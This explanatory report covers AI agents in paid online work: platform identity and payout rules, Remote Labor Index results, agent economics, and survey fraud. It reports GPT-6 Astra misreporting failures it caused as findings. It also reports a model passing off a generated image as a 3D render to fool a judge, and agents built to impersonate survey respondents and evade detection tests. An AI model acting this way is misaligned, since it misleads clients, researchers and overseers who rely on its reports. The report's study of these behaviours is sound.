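# AI agents doing paid online work: jobs, pay and identity

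## How paid online work is organised and where agents enter it

In paid online work, a client posts a job on the internet and pays a worker to deliver the result online, such as a translated leaflet or a few hundred labelled photographs. The client may be one person or a large company. Client and worker often live in different countries and never meet, so they usually deal through a labour platform, a website that matches them and handles the payment. The people who designed these platforms assumed the worker would be human.

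AI agents mean that this is no longer a safe assumption. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or payment services. For example, an agent told to "find data-entry work and do it" might search job listings, write to clients, edit their files and send back the results. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and sets its goal.

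Nobody has an exact count of the people who do online work. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, a study of what it calls online gig work, combined data-science methods with a survey in 12 languages to estimate that there are between 154 million and 435 million workers, or 4.4% to 12% of the global labour force. The range is wide mostly because the data are poor.

### Microtask sites and freelance markets

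The World Bank study splits paid online work into microwork and freelancing. Microwork consists of small, uniform tasks such as tagging images, transcribing text or filling in surveys. Freelancing covers whole projects, such as building a website or translating a document, and longer engagements, such as working as a virtual assistant.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the best-known microtask site for two decades. Amazon named it after a supposed chess-playing machine from the eighteenth century that had a human chess master hidden inside. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, the site had more than 500,000 workers at its height, and a task often paid only a few cents.

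Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* set out a simple process. A client posted a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, a single self-contained question with a fixed reward. A worker signed in, accepted a HIT from a list and submitted an answer before a timer ran out. Workers did not apply for tasks or bargain over them. The client then had 30 days to approve or reject the answer, and the worker earned nothing if it was rejected. Krystal Kauffman came to the site in 2015, after an illness forced her to work from home, and did such tasks full-time. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes the work as marketed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities, and typically underpaid.

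On a freelance market such as Upwork, one of the largest, a client describes a project, freelancers bid for it with a price and a pitch, and the client picks one. Upwork's *Annual Shareholder Report 2025* puts the value of work done through the site that year at $4.0 billion, across more than 180 countries and 130 categories.

The two kinds of platform also differ in how much it matters that a human does the work. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, workers promised to use their own "human intelligence and independent judgment" and not to use robots or scripts instead. Amazon also capped the number of HITs a worker could do in a day, partly to catch people who automated them. On a freelance market, the client more often wants a finished product and may care little how the freelancer made it.

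AI has already changed demand for both microtasks and freelance work. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) states that the site closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Amazon gave no specific reason, but TechRepublic reported that AI systems were taking over some of the simple data tasks sold there. Other microtask sites still operate. Upwork has linked its decline to AI more explicitly. It had earlier identified about 10% of its work by value as more exposed to AI automation, and PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 this part shrank faster than the company had expected. Upwork's active clients fell 4% in a year, to 763,000, and the value of work fell 3.6%, to $966.4 million for the quarter.

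These figures do not show how many agents work on the platforms. When a shop owner asks an AI model to transcribe a recording instead of posting the job, the platform loses that work, but no agent with an account is involved. The question of whom the platform is paying arises only when agents do work on the platform.

### One $200 job, from account to tax record

Suppose a shop owner has the addresses of 400 suppliers scattered through old invoices and wants them in one spreadsheet. She posts the job on Upwork at a fixed price of $200, and a freelancer in the United States wants it.

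A freelancer first needs an account. The account holder is the person or company in whose name the platform registers it. The photograph on an individual's Upwork profile must show the freelancer as they look now. Everyone who registered on Mechanical Turk declared that they were at least 18 and had authority to bind themselves, or the company they represented, to the agreement. Workers were not allowed to let anyone else do tasks through their account. The platform therefore assumes that whoever signs up is an adult who can make a binding agreement and will also do the work.

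The next step is the identity check, in which a platform or bank establishes who a customer is. Banks call the wider duty "know your customer", or KYC. Upwork may require a check when a freelancer is new, when its compliance duties call for one or when something about the account looks wrong, and it repeats checks from time to time. The freelancer has seven days to respond. Freelancers usually provide a government photo ID, sometimes with a short video call or a phone photo so that Upwork can compare their face with the document. The name on the ID must match the name on the withdrawal method and in the tax information. A freelancer who does not complete the check cannot submit proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings.

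The shop owner never sees these documents, only that the freelancer has passed. That assurance is part of what the platform sells her. Upwork's *Trust and safety for clients* lists verification badges for workers, money held safely and help with disputes. This stage assumes that the worker has a face, a date of birth and a government willing to vouch for both.

To bid, the freelancer spends Upwork's tokens, called Connects. Upwork's *About Connects* prices them at $0.15 each, and the number a proposal needs depends on the project's size and the demand for it. If the spreadsheet job needs 12, the bid costs $1.80, and the shop owner may never open the proposal. Upwork describes Connects as a way to encourage thoughtful proposals. That purpose fits a bidder who has limited time and must choose among jobs, but an agent can write a proposal in seconds, so the tokens may be most of what its operator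 spends on a bid.

The shop owner likes the proposal and sends an offer, and when the freelancer accepts, they have a contract. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a model-written summary of changes to Upwork's terms, Upwork clarified in July 2026 that the contract binds once either party accepts an offer through the platform. Under Mechanical Turk's agreement, Amazon was not a party to the transactions between clients and workers and did not have to settle their disputes. Both platforms were designed for workers who can make a promise and be held responsible for breaking it.

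Upwork charges the shop owner as soon as she sends the offer. The $200 goes into escrow, an account that holds the money until the work is done, and she also pays Upwork's client fees. Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?* says the early charge lets the freelancer see that the funds exist and start work with confidence. The arrangement is meant for two strangers who each have some reason to fear that the other will vanish, and it does not depend on the worker being human.

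Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* sets out the timetable for delivery and acceptance. Once the freelancer uploads and submits the spreadsheet, the shop owner has 14 days to review it. She can approve it or ask for changes, and if she asks for changes, the 14 days start again when the freelancer resubmits. If she does nothing, Upwork releases the money automatically. If she asks for a refund, the freelancer has seven days to agree or dispute it. The worker therefore has to be reachable and able to argue a case, and an agent could do both.

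After approval, Upwork holds the money for five more days to guard against fraud and chargebacks, where a card company reverses a client's payment. If the shop owner never replies, the money therefore becomes available 19 days after the work is submitted. Upwork also takes a service fee, which it sets for each contract at between 0% and 15%. At 10%, the fee on this job is $20 and the freelancer can withdraw $180, which leaves $178.20 after the cost of the bid.

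That withdrawal is the payout, the transfer of earnings from a platform to the worker's bank account or wallet. In this job the payout is in dollars, which are fiat money, meaning money issued by a state, as opposed to cryptocurrency. The difference matters because a program can create its own cryptocurrency wallet, while a bank opens an account only for a customer it can identify. At payout, the platform assumes that the worker already has a bank account under the name on the ID.

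The last stage is the tax record. An American freelancer must file Form W-9, which records a legal name and taxpayer number for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If the freelancer has no valid form on file, Upwork must withhold tax from their earnings, and they cannot withdraw the money. Freelancers who are not US taxpayers file a different form. At the end of the year, Upwork may also send the IRS a Form 1099-K, which states the total it paid the freelancer. According to Upwork, the federal threshold for 2025 was $20,000 and 200 transactions, with lower limits in some states. A single $200 job falls far below the federal threshold, but the freelancer still has to declare it. Like Upwork, Mechanical Turk treated the worker as a taxpayer, but it required a tax interview at the start, before the worker could do any HITs.

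### Three ways an agent can be involved

The shop owner could receive exactly the same spreadsheet under three quite different arrangements.

In the most ordinary case, the freelancer uses AI as a tool. She has a model pull the addresses out of the invoices, checks the doubtful ones herself and submits the result. *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*, from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, describes Upwork terms that allow generative AI and make the worker responsible for using it honestly. For example, freelancers may not pass off AI output as their own original work if the client has prohibited AI in the contract. Every assumption in the previous section still holds, because a named person did the job with the help of software.

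In the second arrangement, an operator runs an agent that does the whole job. The agent finds the listing, writes the proposal, builds the spreadsheet and answers the shop owner's questions. The account, ID and bank details belong to the operator, who may never open the file. Upwork has begun to allow agents at some of these stages. According to ConductAtlas, a limited test programme added in July 2026 lets users connect outside agents to their accounts. These agents can read information freely and draft certain actions for the user to confirm, but the user must log in personally for anything that makes a contract binding or moves money. Users are responsible for everything their agents do.

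The third arrangement is an agent meant to earn for itself. Its operator sets it up to find work, collect the pay and spend it on its own running costs, such as computing time, without passing earnings on to anyone. That intention gives the agent no standing with a bank or a tax office. If the $180 goes to the operator's bank account, the operator has been paid, and the arrangement looks to everyone else like the second one. To hold the money without using a person's account, the agent needs a way to receive it outside the banking system, which in practice probably means cryptocurrency.

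### Ability and a name

In the $200 job, a good enough agent can write a persuasive bid and produce a correct spreadsheet. The account, identity check, contract, payout and tax record depend on who the worker is, so a more capable agent gets no further with them. The central difficulty with agents as paid workers is that even when an agent can do the work, collecting the pay requires a named party who can be held to account.

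The name can be a company's instead of a person's. Form W-9 accepts a business name and an employer identification number, and Upwork has agency accounts, where the platform pays the agency and the agency pays its own freelancers. Unlike a program, though, a company is recognised by law, with a registration and people who act for it.

International labour law has so far also assumed that the worker is human. The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), adopted on June 12, defines a digital platform worker as "a person employed or engaged to work" through a platform for pay. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the second ratification. The convention leaves "person" undefined, but its protections include the right to leave a job that threatens one's life or health, which makes little sense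 for software. It is harder to tell whether the definition covers the operator in the second arrangement, who holds the account and receives the money but may have done none of the work.

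## How much freelance work agents can complete, and at what cost

The shop owner's $200 spreadsheet is fairly simple, and a good agent could probably make it. Freelance markets also sell floor plans, advertisements and video games. An operator who hopes to make money from an agent needs to know how many jobs across this range it can finish to a client's satisfaction, and what each attempt costs. The best evidence on completion comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. There is much less evidence on cost.

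### How the Remote Labor Index works

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site, and bought samples of their past work. The researchers added some projects from elsewhere, discarded any that did not suit a standard test, and kept 240. Each project consists of a written brief, the files a worker needs and the professional's finished work. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, video, architecture and data entry. The index does not include microtasks such as surveys, where the client wants a human answer.

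The median project paid $200, the same as the shop owner's job, and took the professional 11.5 hours. The averages are higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects are very large. The most expensive cost $22,500. Freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some prices are their estimates of a fair price for redoing the work.

An agent receives the brief and the files and returns a finished product. Three human evaluators independently compare it with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the job they had paid for. The majority decision counts. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's, with no credit for partly completed projects.

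Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgment after trying detailed checklists. They found that a deliverable could satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Evaluators must forgive a minor flaw in the agent's version if the professional's has a similar one.

The judging appears reliable, although the first round was an easy test of it because nearly all the work failed, often in obvious ways. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but the researchers expected agreement to fall as agents improved. The researchers also rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of them reviewed 50 random projects and found no good work that evaluators had rejected. Evaluators know which deliverable came from the agent, which might make them harsher.

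The index measures how often an agent's work matches that of one professional who is known to have satisfied the brief. Mazeika and colleagues did not give the same briefs to a second set of freelancers, some of whom would presumably have failed to match the original, so a score of 100% does not represent the human level.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

When the index came out in October 2025, the best of the six agents tested was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Evaluators rated 45.6% of the agents' deliverables as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete, and 17.6% contained corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts.

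The completion rate rose quickly in 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models, the best of which was Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%. The previous best was 4.17%. Early coverage gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of the full 240.

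The largest jump in automation rate came in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a rate of 41.3% for that model, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing 3D objects, hardware and animation. The index contains many such projects, which may account for much of the improvement.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 (calculated) | Source |
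|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

The rise came partly from better models and partly from giving the agents more time, money and software. In 2025, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, and some agents worked in one-hour sessions. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety gave the three models it tested up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one. It capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text processed.

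The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate their own output and seldom look at it critically. The worker agent reads the brief and produces a deliverable. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares what it finds with the brief, as a demanding client would. It sends back a list of faults, the worker revises, and the two continue until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center says the loop improves results, but it does not separate this effect from that of the newer models.

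An operator could copy this arrangement, but every round of criticism and revision uses the model again, so a higher success rate comes with a higher running cost.

### Why AI judges overrated the newer models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge opens and inspects both deliverables, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The center adjusted the judge's pass mark until it approved about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the 3.3% approved by human evaluators.

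The judge greatly overestimated pass rates for models it had not seen. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the human evaluators' 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times their 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is of some use for tracking progress.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. One project asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model with no surface textures and an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of from the model. A judge has to open the model in the right program and look at its shape to catch the substitution, and current agents are still weak at using such software. Newer models also probably make work that looks better at first glance, so a pass mark that screened out crude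 failures lets subtler ones through.

This is a practical problem for anyone who runs an agent without checking its work. Suppose an operator used the AI judge to decide which of GPT-5.5's deliverables to send to clients. Even if the judge approved everything the human evaluators accepted, about 65% of the work it approved would be work the evaluators had rejected. For Opus 4.8, the share would be at least 56%. The critic in the worker's loop is also an AI agent and probably misses some of the same faults.

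### Longer jobs were not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long the professional had taken, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The center therefore concluded that it could not use the index to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. Researchers often rate AI models by that estimate, which assumes that models do better on shorter tasks.

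The reason seems to be that, across such different kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving video game fairly quickly, but current agents cannot do either well. A model may take minutes to finish digital art or coding work that can take a person hours. Within coding alone, though, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI.

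This matters commercially because projects on the index that take more working time also have higher prices. If a $600 project is no harder for an agent than a $200 one, the operator should generally choose the $600 one. The evidence is still fairly weak. Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 20 projects, so dividing the successes into several groups leaves very few in each.

### Clear briefs and real clients

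The projects in the index are real, but they are neater than the jobs an agent would find on Upwork. The professional who had already completed each project supplied its brief and files, so these were known to be sufficient. Mazeika and colleagues then asked for anything missing, replaced poor-quality files and put every brief into the same format. They left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

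Some of the shop owner's invoices might be unreadable, two suppliers might share a name, and she might decide halfway through that she also wants phone numbers. A freelancer would notice these problems and write to her, but the 2025 instructions barred the agents from asking questions.

Some features of the index make it harder than the market. Agents on the index don't get the answers or requests for changes that a real client can give. The researchers also excluded content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. A figure for all freelance work might therefore be higher or lower than the index's. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work in February 2026. It concluded that as AI improved on them, it would become more economically useful, but that their tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

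Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's jobs, which depend more on knowing the organisation. In early 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to give AI several of his tasks and found that it failed at all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked acceptable but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Another agent moved part of an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, then got stuck on the footnotes.

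Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended this to a larger set of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. They scored each result against a list of requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

That figure isn't directly comparable to Fable 5.1's much lower 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, because Epoch gives partial credit and the index does not. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the final write-up might have believed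 it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's house style, while a staff designer made a simple one. Freelance clients often have similar preferences and may not be able to explain them in a brief.

Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the index. Epoch's choice of tasks explains some of the difference between the two results. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once a model can do them, the remaining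 ones will always look hard.

For the shop owner's spreadsheet, the index is probably the better guide. The job has a clear result, needs little knowledge of her business and is a type of work that agents could sometimes do even in 2025. An agent's chance of completing it may well be above the index's average.

### When a run pays for itself

Success rates alone do not tell an operator whether to take a job, because failed attempts also cost money. A simple formula combines the two:

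Expected profit = success rate × price × (1 − fee) − running cost

Here the running cost is what the operator pays for the model and computing time on each attempt. The formula assumes that the client pays in full for good work and nothing for bad work. Setting the profit to zero gives the success rate at which the operator breaks even:

Break-even success rate = running cost ÷ (price × (1 − fee))

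If the platform takes 10%, as in the earlier example, a successful $200 job brings in $180. To break even, the agent has to succeed about 28% of the time if each attempt costs $50 (50 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.28), and about 83% of the time if each attempt costs $150. The last column below uses the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 achieved on the index.

| Price of job | Running cost | Break-even success rate | Expected profit at 41.3% success |
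|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $50 | 28% | $24 |
| $200 | $150 | 83% | −$76 |
| $600 | $50 | 9% | $173 |
| $600 | $150 | 28% | $73 |

The running costs in this table are the spending caps that the Center for AI Safety set for its 2026 tests, and actual costs may have been well below them. The center set the caps high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects. It did not publish an average cost, and Anthropic gives none for Fable 5.2's result.

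The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task and took 45 minutes (cited in O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). At that cost, a $200 job would break even if the agent succeeded about 15% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because the tasks come from a general set of AI tests. A freelance project with 3D models, video and several rounds of feedback could cost much more, and a short data-entry job could cost less.

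The formula can also make a bad agent look profitable. In 2025, the average attempt on the index cost $2.34. At Manus's success rate of 2.5%, a $200 job would have brought in $4.50 per attempt on average, so an operator with average costs would have made about $2 per attempt while failing 39 clients out of 40. No operator could keep that up on a real platform. The formula leaves out the cost of bids, the time spent on disputes and the effect of bad reviews on future work.

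Paying for bids raises the success rate an operator needs to break even. A bid on the shop owner's job costs $1.80, so if one bid in ten wins, the operator spends $18 on bids for each job it wins. With a running cost of $50, this raises the break-even rate on a $200 job from 28% to 38%.

Failures may cost more than bids. Suppose each rejected job also costs the operator $50 in time spent on the dispute and lost future work. Ignoring bids, the operator then breaks even at a 43% success rate, slightly above Fable 5.2's average on the index. Both of these added costs are assumptions, since none of the tests involved live clients. Under these assumptions, even the 41.3% rate would leave little room for error on a typical $200 job, while a $600 job would leave much more. Actual earnings also depend on whether the operator can get the money out of the platform.

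### What human help might be worth

A freelancer can also use an agent for a first draft and then correct it herself. The Remote Labor Index does not measure this, because its agents worked without human help, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how much correction would be worthwhile.

The median project took 11.5 hours and paid $200. After a 10% fee, a freelancer who did all the work herself would earn about $15.65 an hour. If she buys an agent's draft for $50, she keeps $130 and earns more per hour as long as checking and repairing it takes less than about 8.3 hours. With a $150 draft, she keeps only $30 and the limit falls to 1.9 hours. A cheap but flawed draft can be worth buying even when the agent would almost never complete the project alone.

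There is little direct evidence on how long such repairs take. Evaluators on the index took an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether a deliverable was acceptable, but they had the professional's finished version beside them and did not have to fix anything. Hong and colleagues found the models' output at Epoch potentially helpful but stressed that a person still had to find and correct each mistake. Ho preferred to rewrite the article from scratch, so a draft can sometimes save no time. Repair time depends largely on the type of fault. A freelancer could fill in a few missing addresses in minutes but might have to start again on a 3D model with the wrong shape.

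## Tasks where the client is paying for a human answer

The shop owner does not mind how her spreadsheet was made as long as the addresses are right. Suppose she wants to rename her shop and offers 200 people $1 each to say which of two names they prefer. An agent could answer 200 times and give a sensible reason each time, but she would still not know what people think of the names. She might be worse off than if nobody had replied, because she would trust the answers and choose a name based on them.

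Clients buy survey answers and participation in psychology experiments because a person supplies them, whereas they buy logos, scripts and translations for the result. Many of the human ratings that companies use to train AI are also bought because they come from people. A developer pays people to compare a model's answers, then trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If a rater secretly uses another model to choose, the developer pays for human preferences but receives model output it could have generated itself.

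A client can sort most jobs by asking whether she would still want the answer if she knew no person had produced it. If she would not, a more capable agent is no more useful to her, and its answers are harder to distinguish from human ones.

### Transcripts, reviews and edited drafts

Most clients who pay for transcription would now accept an accurate transcript from any source. Transcription looks like human work because people did it for so long. Amazon Mechanical Turk listed it among the things that people do much better than computers, but that was a reason to hire people only while it was true. A company measuring the errors of its speech-recognition software still has a reason to want human transcripts, because a transcript from similar software might repeat the same errors.

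A product review is worth reading because the reviewer has used the product. An agent can summarise a thousand reviews of a pair of shoes, and a client might pay for the summary, but neither an agent nor a person who never wore the shoes can report how they felt after a month. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* barred clients from asking workers to write fake reviews, so having a human author was not enough to make a review acceptable.

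The hardest case is when a person edits an AI draft. For a logo or a leaflet, this is ordinary freelance work, and Upwork generally allows it. For a survey answer, it depends on whose opinion the answer gives. A worker who already has an opinion and uses a chatbot only to fix her grammar has still given her own view, but if she asks the chatbot for an opinion and changes a few words, the answer is mostly the model's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI that changes only the wording of an answer and AI that shapes how the person arrives at it.

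Many workers seem to want help with wording. In a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, the most common reason for using AI was difficulty expressing one's thoughts, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researcher who receives the answer usually can't tell which kind of help the worker had, so *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counted both kinds as AI use.

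### Mechanical Turk's rule against automated answers

Mechanical Turk banned automated answers on every task, even transcription, on the grounds that the site sold human judgment and an automated answer is "not human intelligence". Workers could use scripts to find and preview tasks, provided the scripts did not replace their judgment, collect data from the site or disrupt it. Amazon could close the account of anyone who automated the answers and keep the money they had not yet withdrawn.

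This rule did little for a client who only wanted an accurate transcript, but a psychologist depended on it. The site stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and shut down two months later. Researchers had found a great many automated answers there, but Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, so it is not evidence that those answers had ruined the site.

### An agent that takes surveys

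The best-known demonstration that an agent can pass as a survey participant is *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, *PNAS*, November 2025). It describes a program with two parts. One reads the questions and enters the answers. The other is an AI model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests) that answers as an invented person, whose age, income, education and home state Westwood drew at random using census figures. The program also records its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

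Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new invented person each time. He included 20 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who are not reading properly. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Its answers were also consistent with one another. The rent it reported rose with income, and its invented parents over 65 spent no time at children's sports events.

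Answers this coherent can do more damage than random ones, which mostly add noise. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a country if it is not a democracy. In an earlier human sample, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% a strike on a democracy. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap almost four times as wide. When asked, it could usually guess the researchers' hypothesis. A researcher with such data would see a strong result in the expected direction and have little reason to doubt it.

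Political polls are vulnerable to fake respondents because elections are often close. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

He put the cost of the AI model at about $0.05 per survey. At a typical payment of $1.50, that leaves the operator $1.45, a far better margin than on the freelance projects in the previous section. The operator also runs little risk of failing to satisfy the client, who has no correct answer to compare with.

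The experiment left out much of what an operator would have to do to earn that money. To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of the answers directly, without entering them on a survey site. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing a survey from a link is much easier than opening an account on a managed platform, building a believable history and taking part repeatedly without being noticed. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and *PNAS* rejected their letter, but the objection is still a good one. Westwood showed what an agent could do when given a survey, and did not claim that agents already dominated survey sites.

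### How common AI answers are

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used AI on a text-summarising task. This was the first widely cited estimate, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It was a poor guide to paid research in general because chatbots are especially good at summarising.

Xu and Malkin used a more typical survey, about drones and privacy, and recruited 250 people in July and August 2025. They used records of how people filled in the survey to judge whether AI had helped with at least one written answer. The share of participants judged to have had such help was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants. They found no participants using agents that operate a web browser.

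Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led a larger search for agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. The detection tool flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers probably didn't come from modern agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, those answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the AI chatbots that Gordon's team ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The team concluded that the flagged answers came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

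Prolific paid for this study, built the detection tool, and stands to benefit from the finding that its participants are human. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, pointing out that outside researchers cannot examine the tool.

An independent test reached a similar conclusion about Prolific, though not about every other site. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, so the researchers knew that humans were answering. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The researchers kept five tests that people rarely failed and ordinary commercial agents often failed, and flagged anyone who failed at least one. That rule flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on Mechanical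 Turk. Rates on the other five platforms ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%. Prolific's rate, based on 200 respondents, was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate.

Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could pass the tests. All six agents whose designers had not seen the tests failed. One designer who knew the tests in advance built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Westwood's figure of $0.05 is therefore probably too low for a site with good defences, at least for now.

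The most direct evidence on people who consult a chatbot comes from their own chat records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with the 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for help with 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the share did not rise detectably over that period.

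| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People with AI help on at least one written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Gordon's team | Respondents flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% | Not studied |

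Much of the spread in these figures comes from what each team counted. Gordon's team looked for programs that had taken the whole survey. Zhang and colleagues used tests that people can also fail if they paste in text or look things up. Xu and Malkin included anyone who had a chatbot tidy up a sentence. All three teams still found much higher figures for Mechanical Turk than for Prolific.

The 1.0% could be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those records. It could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does. Use also varied widely among the workers. Although 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, 21 of the 408 accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

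A small share of AI answers can greatly affect the results of some studies and barely affect others. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

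### What a check at sign-up leaves open

Mechanical Turk also had an identity check, and workers who failed it could not take part, but the platform still had by far the highest rates of suspected AI use. The check gave some information about the person who opened the account, but the researcher needs to know who answered each question.

The account may have changed hands in between. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. The check can also miss AI answers when the account's owner is doing the work. Prolific verifies its participants' identities, and the workers in the chat-record study were real people who sometimes passed a question to ChatGPT. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the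 rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. Even a face scan at the start of every survey would have missed this use of ChatGPT, because the right person was at the keyboard. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, would also miss it if the worker showed the credential only at the start.

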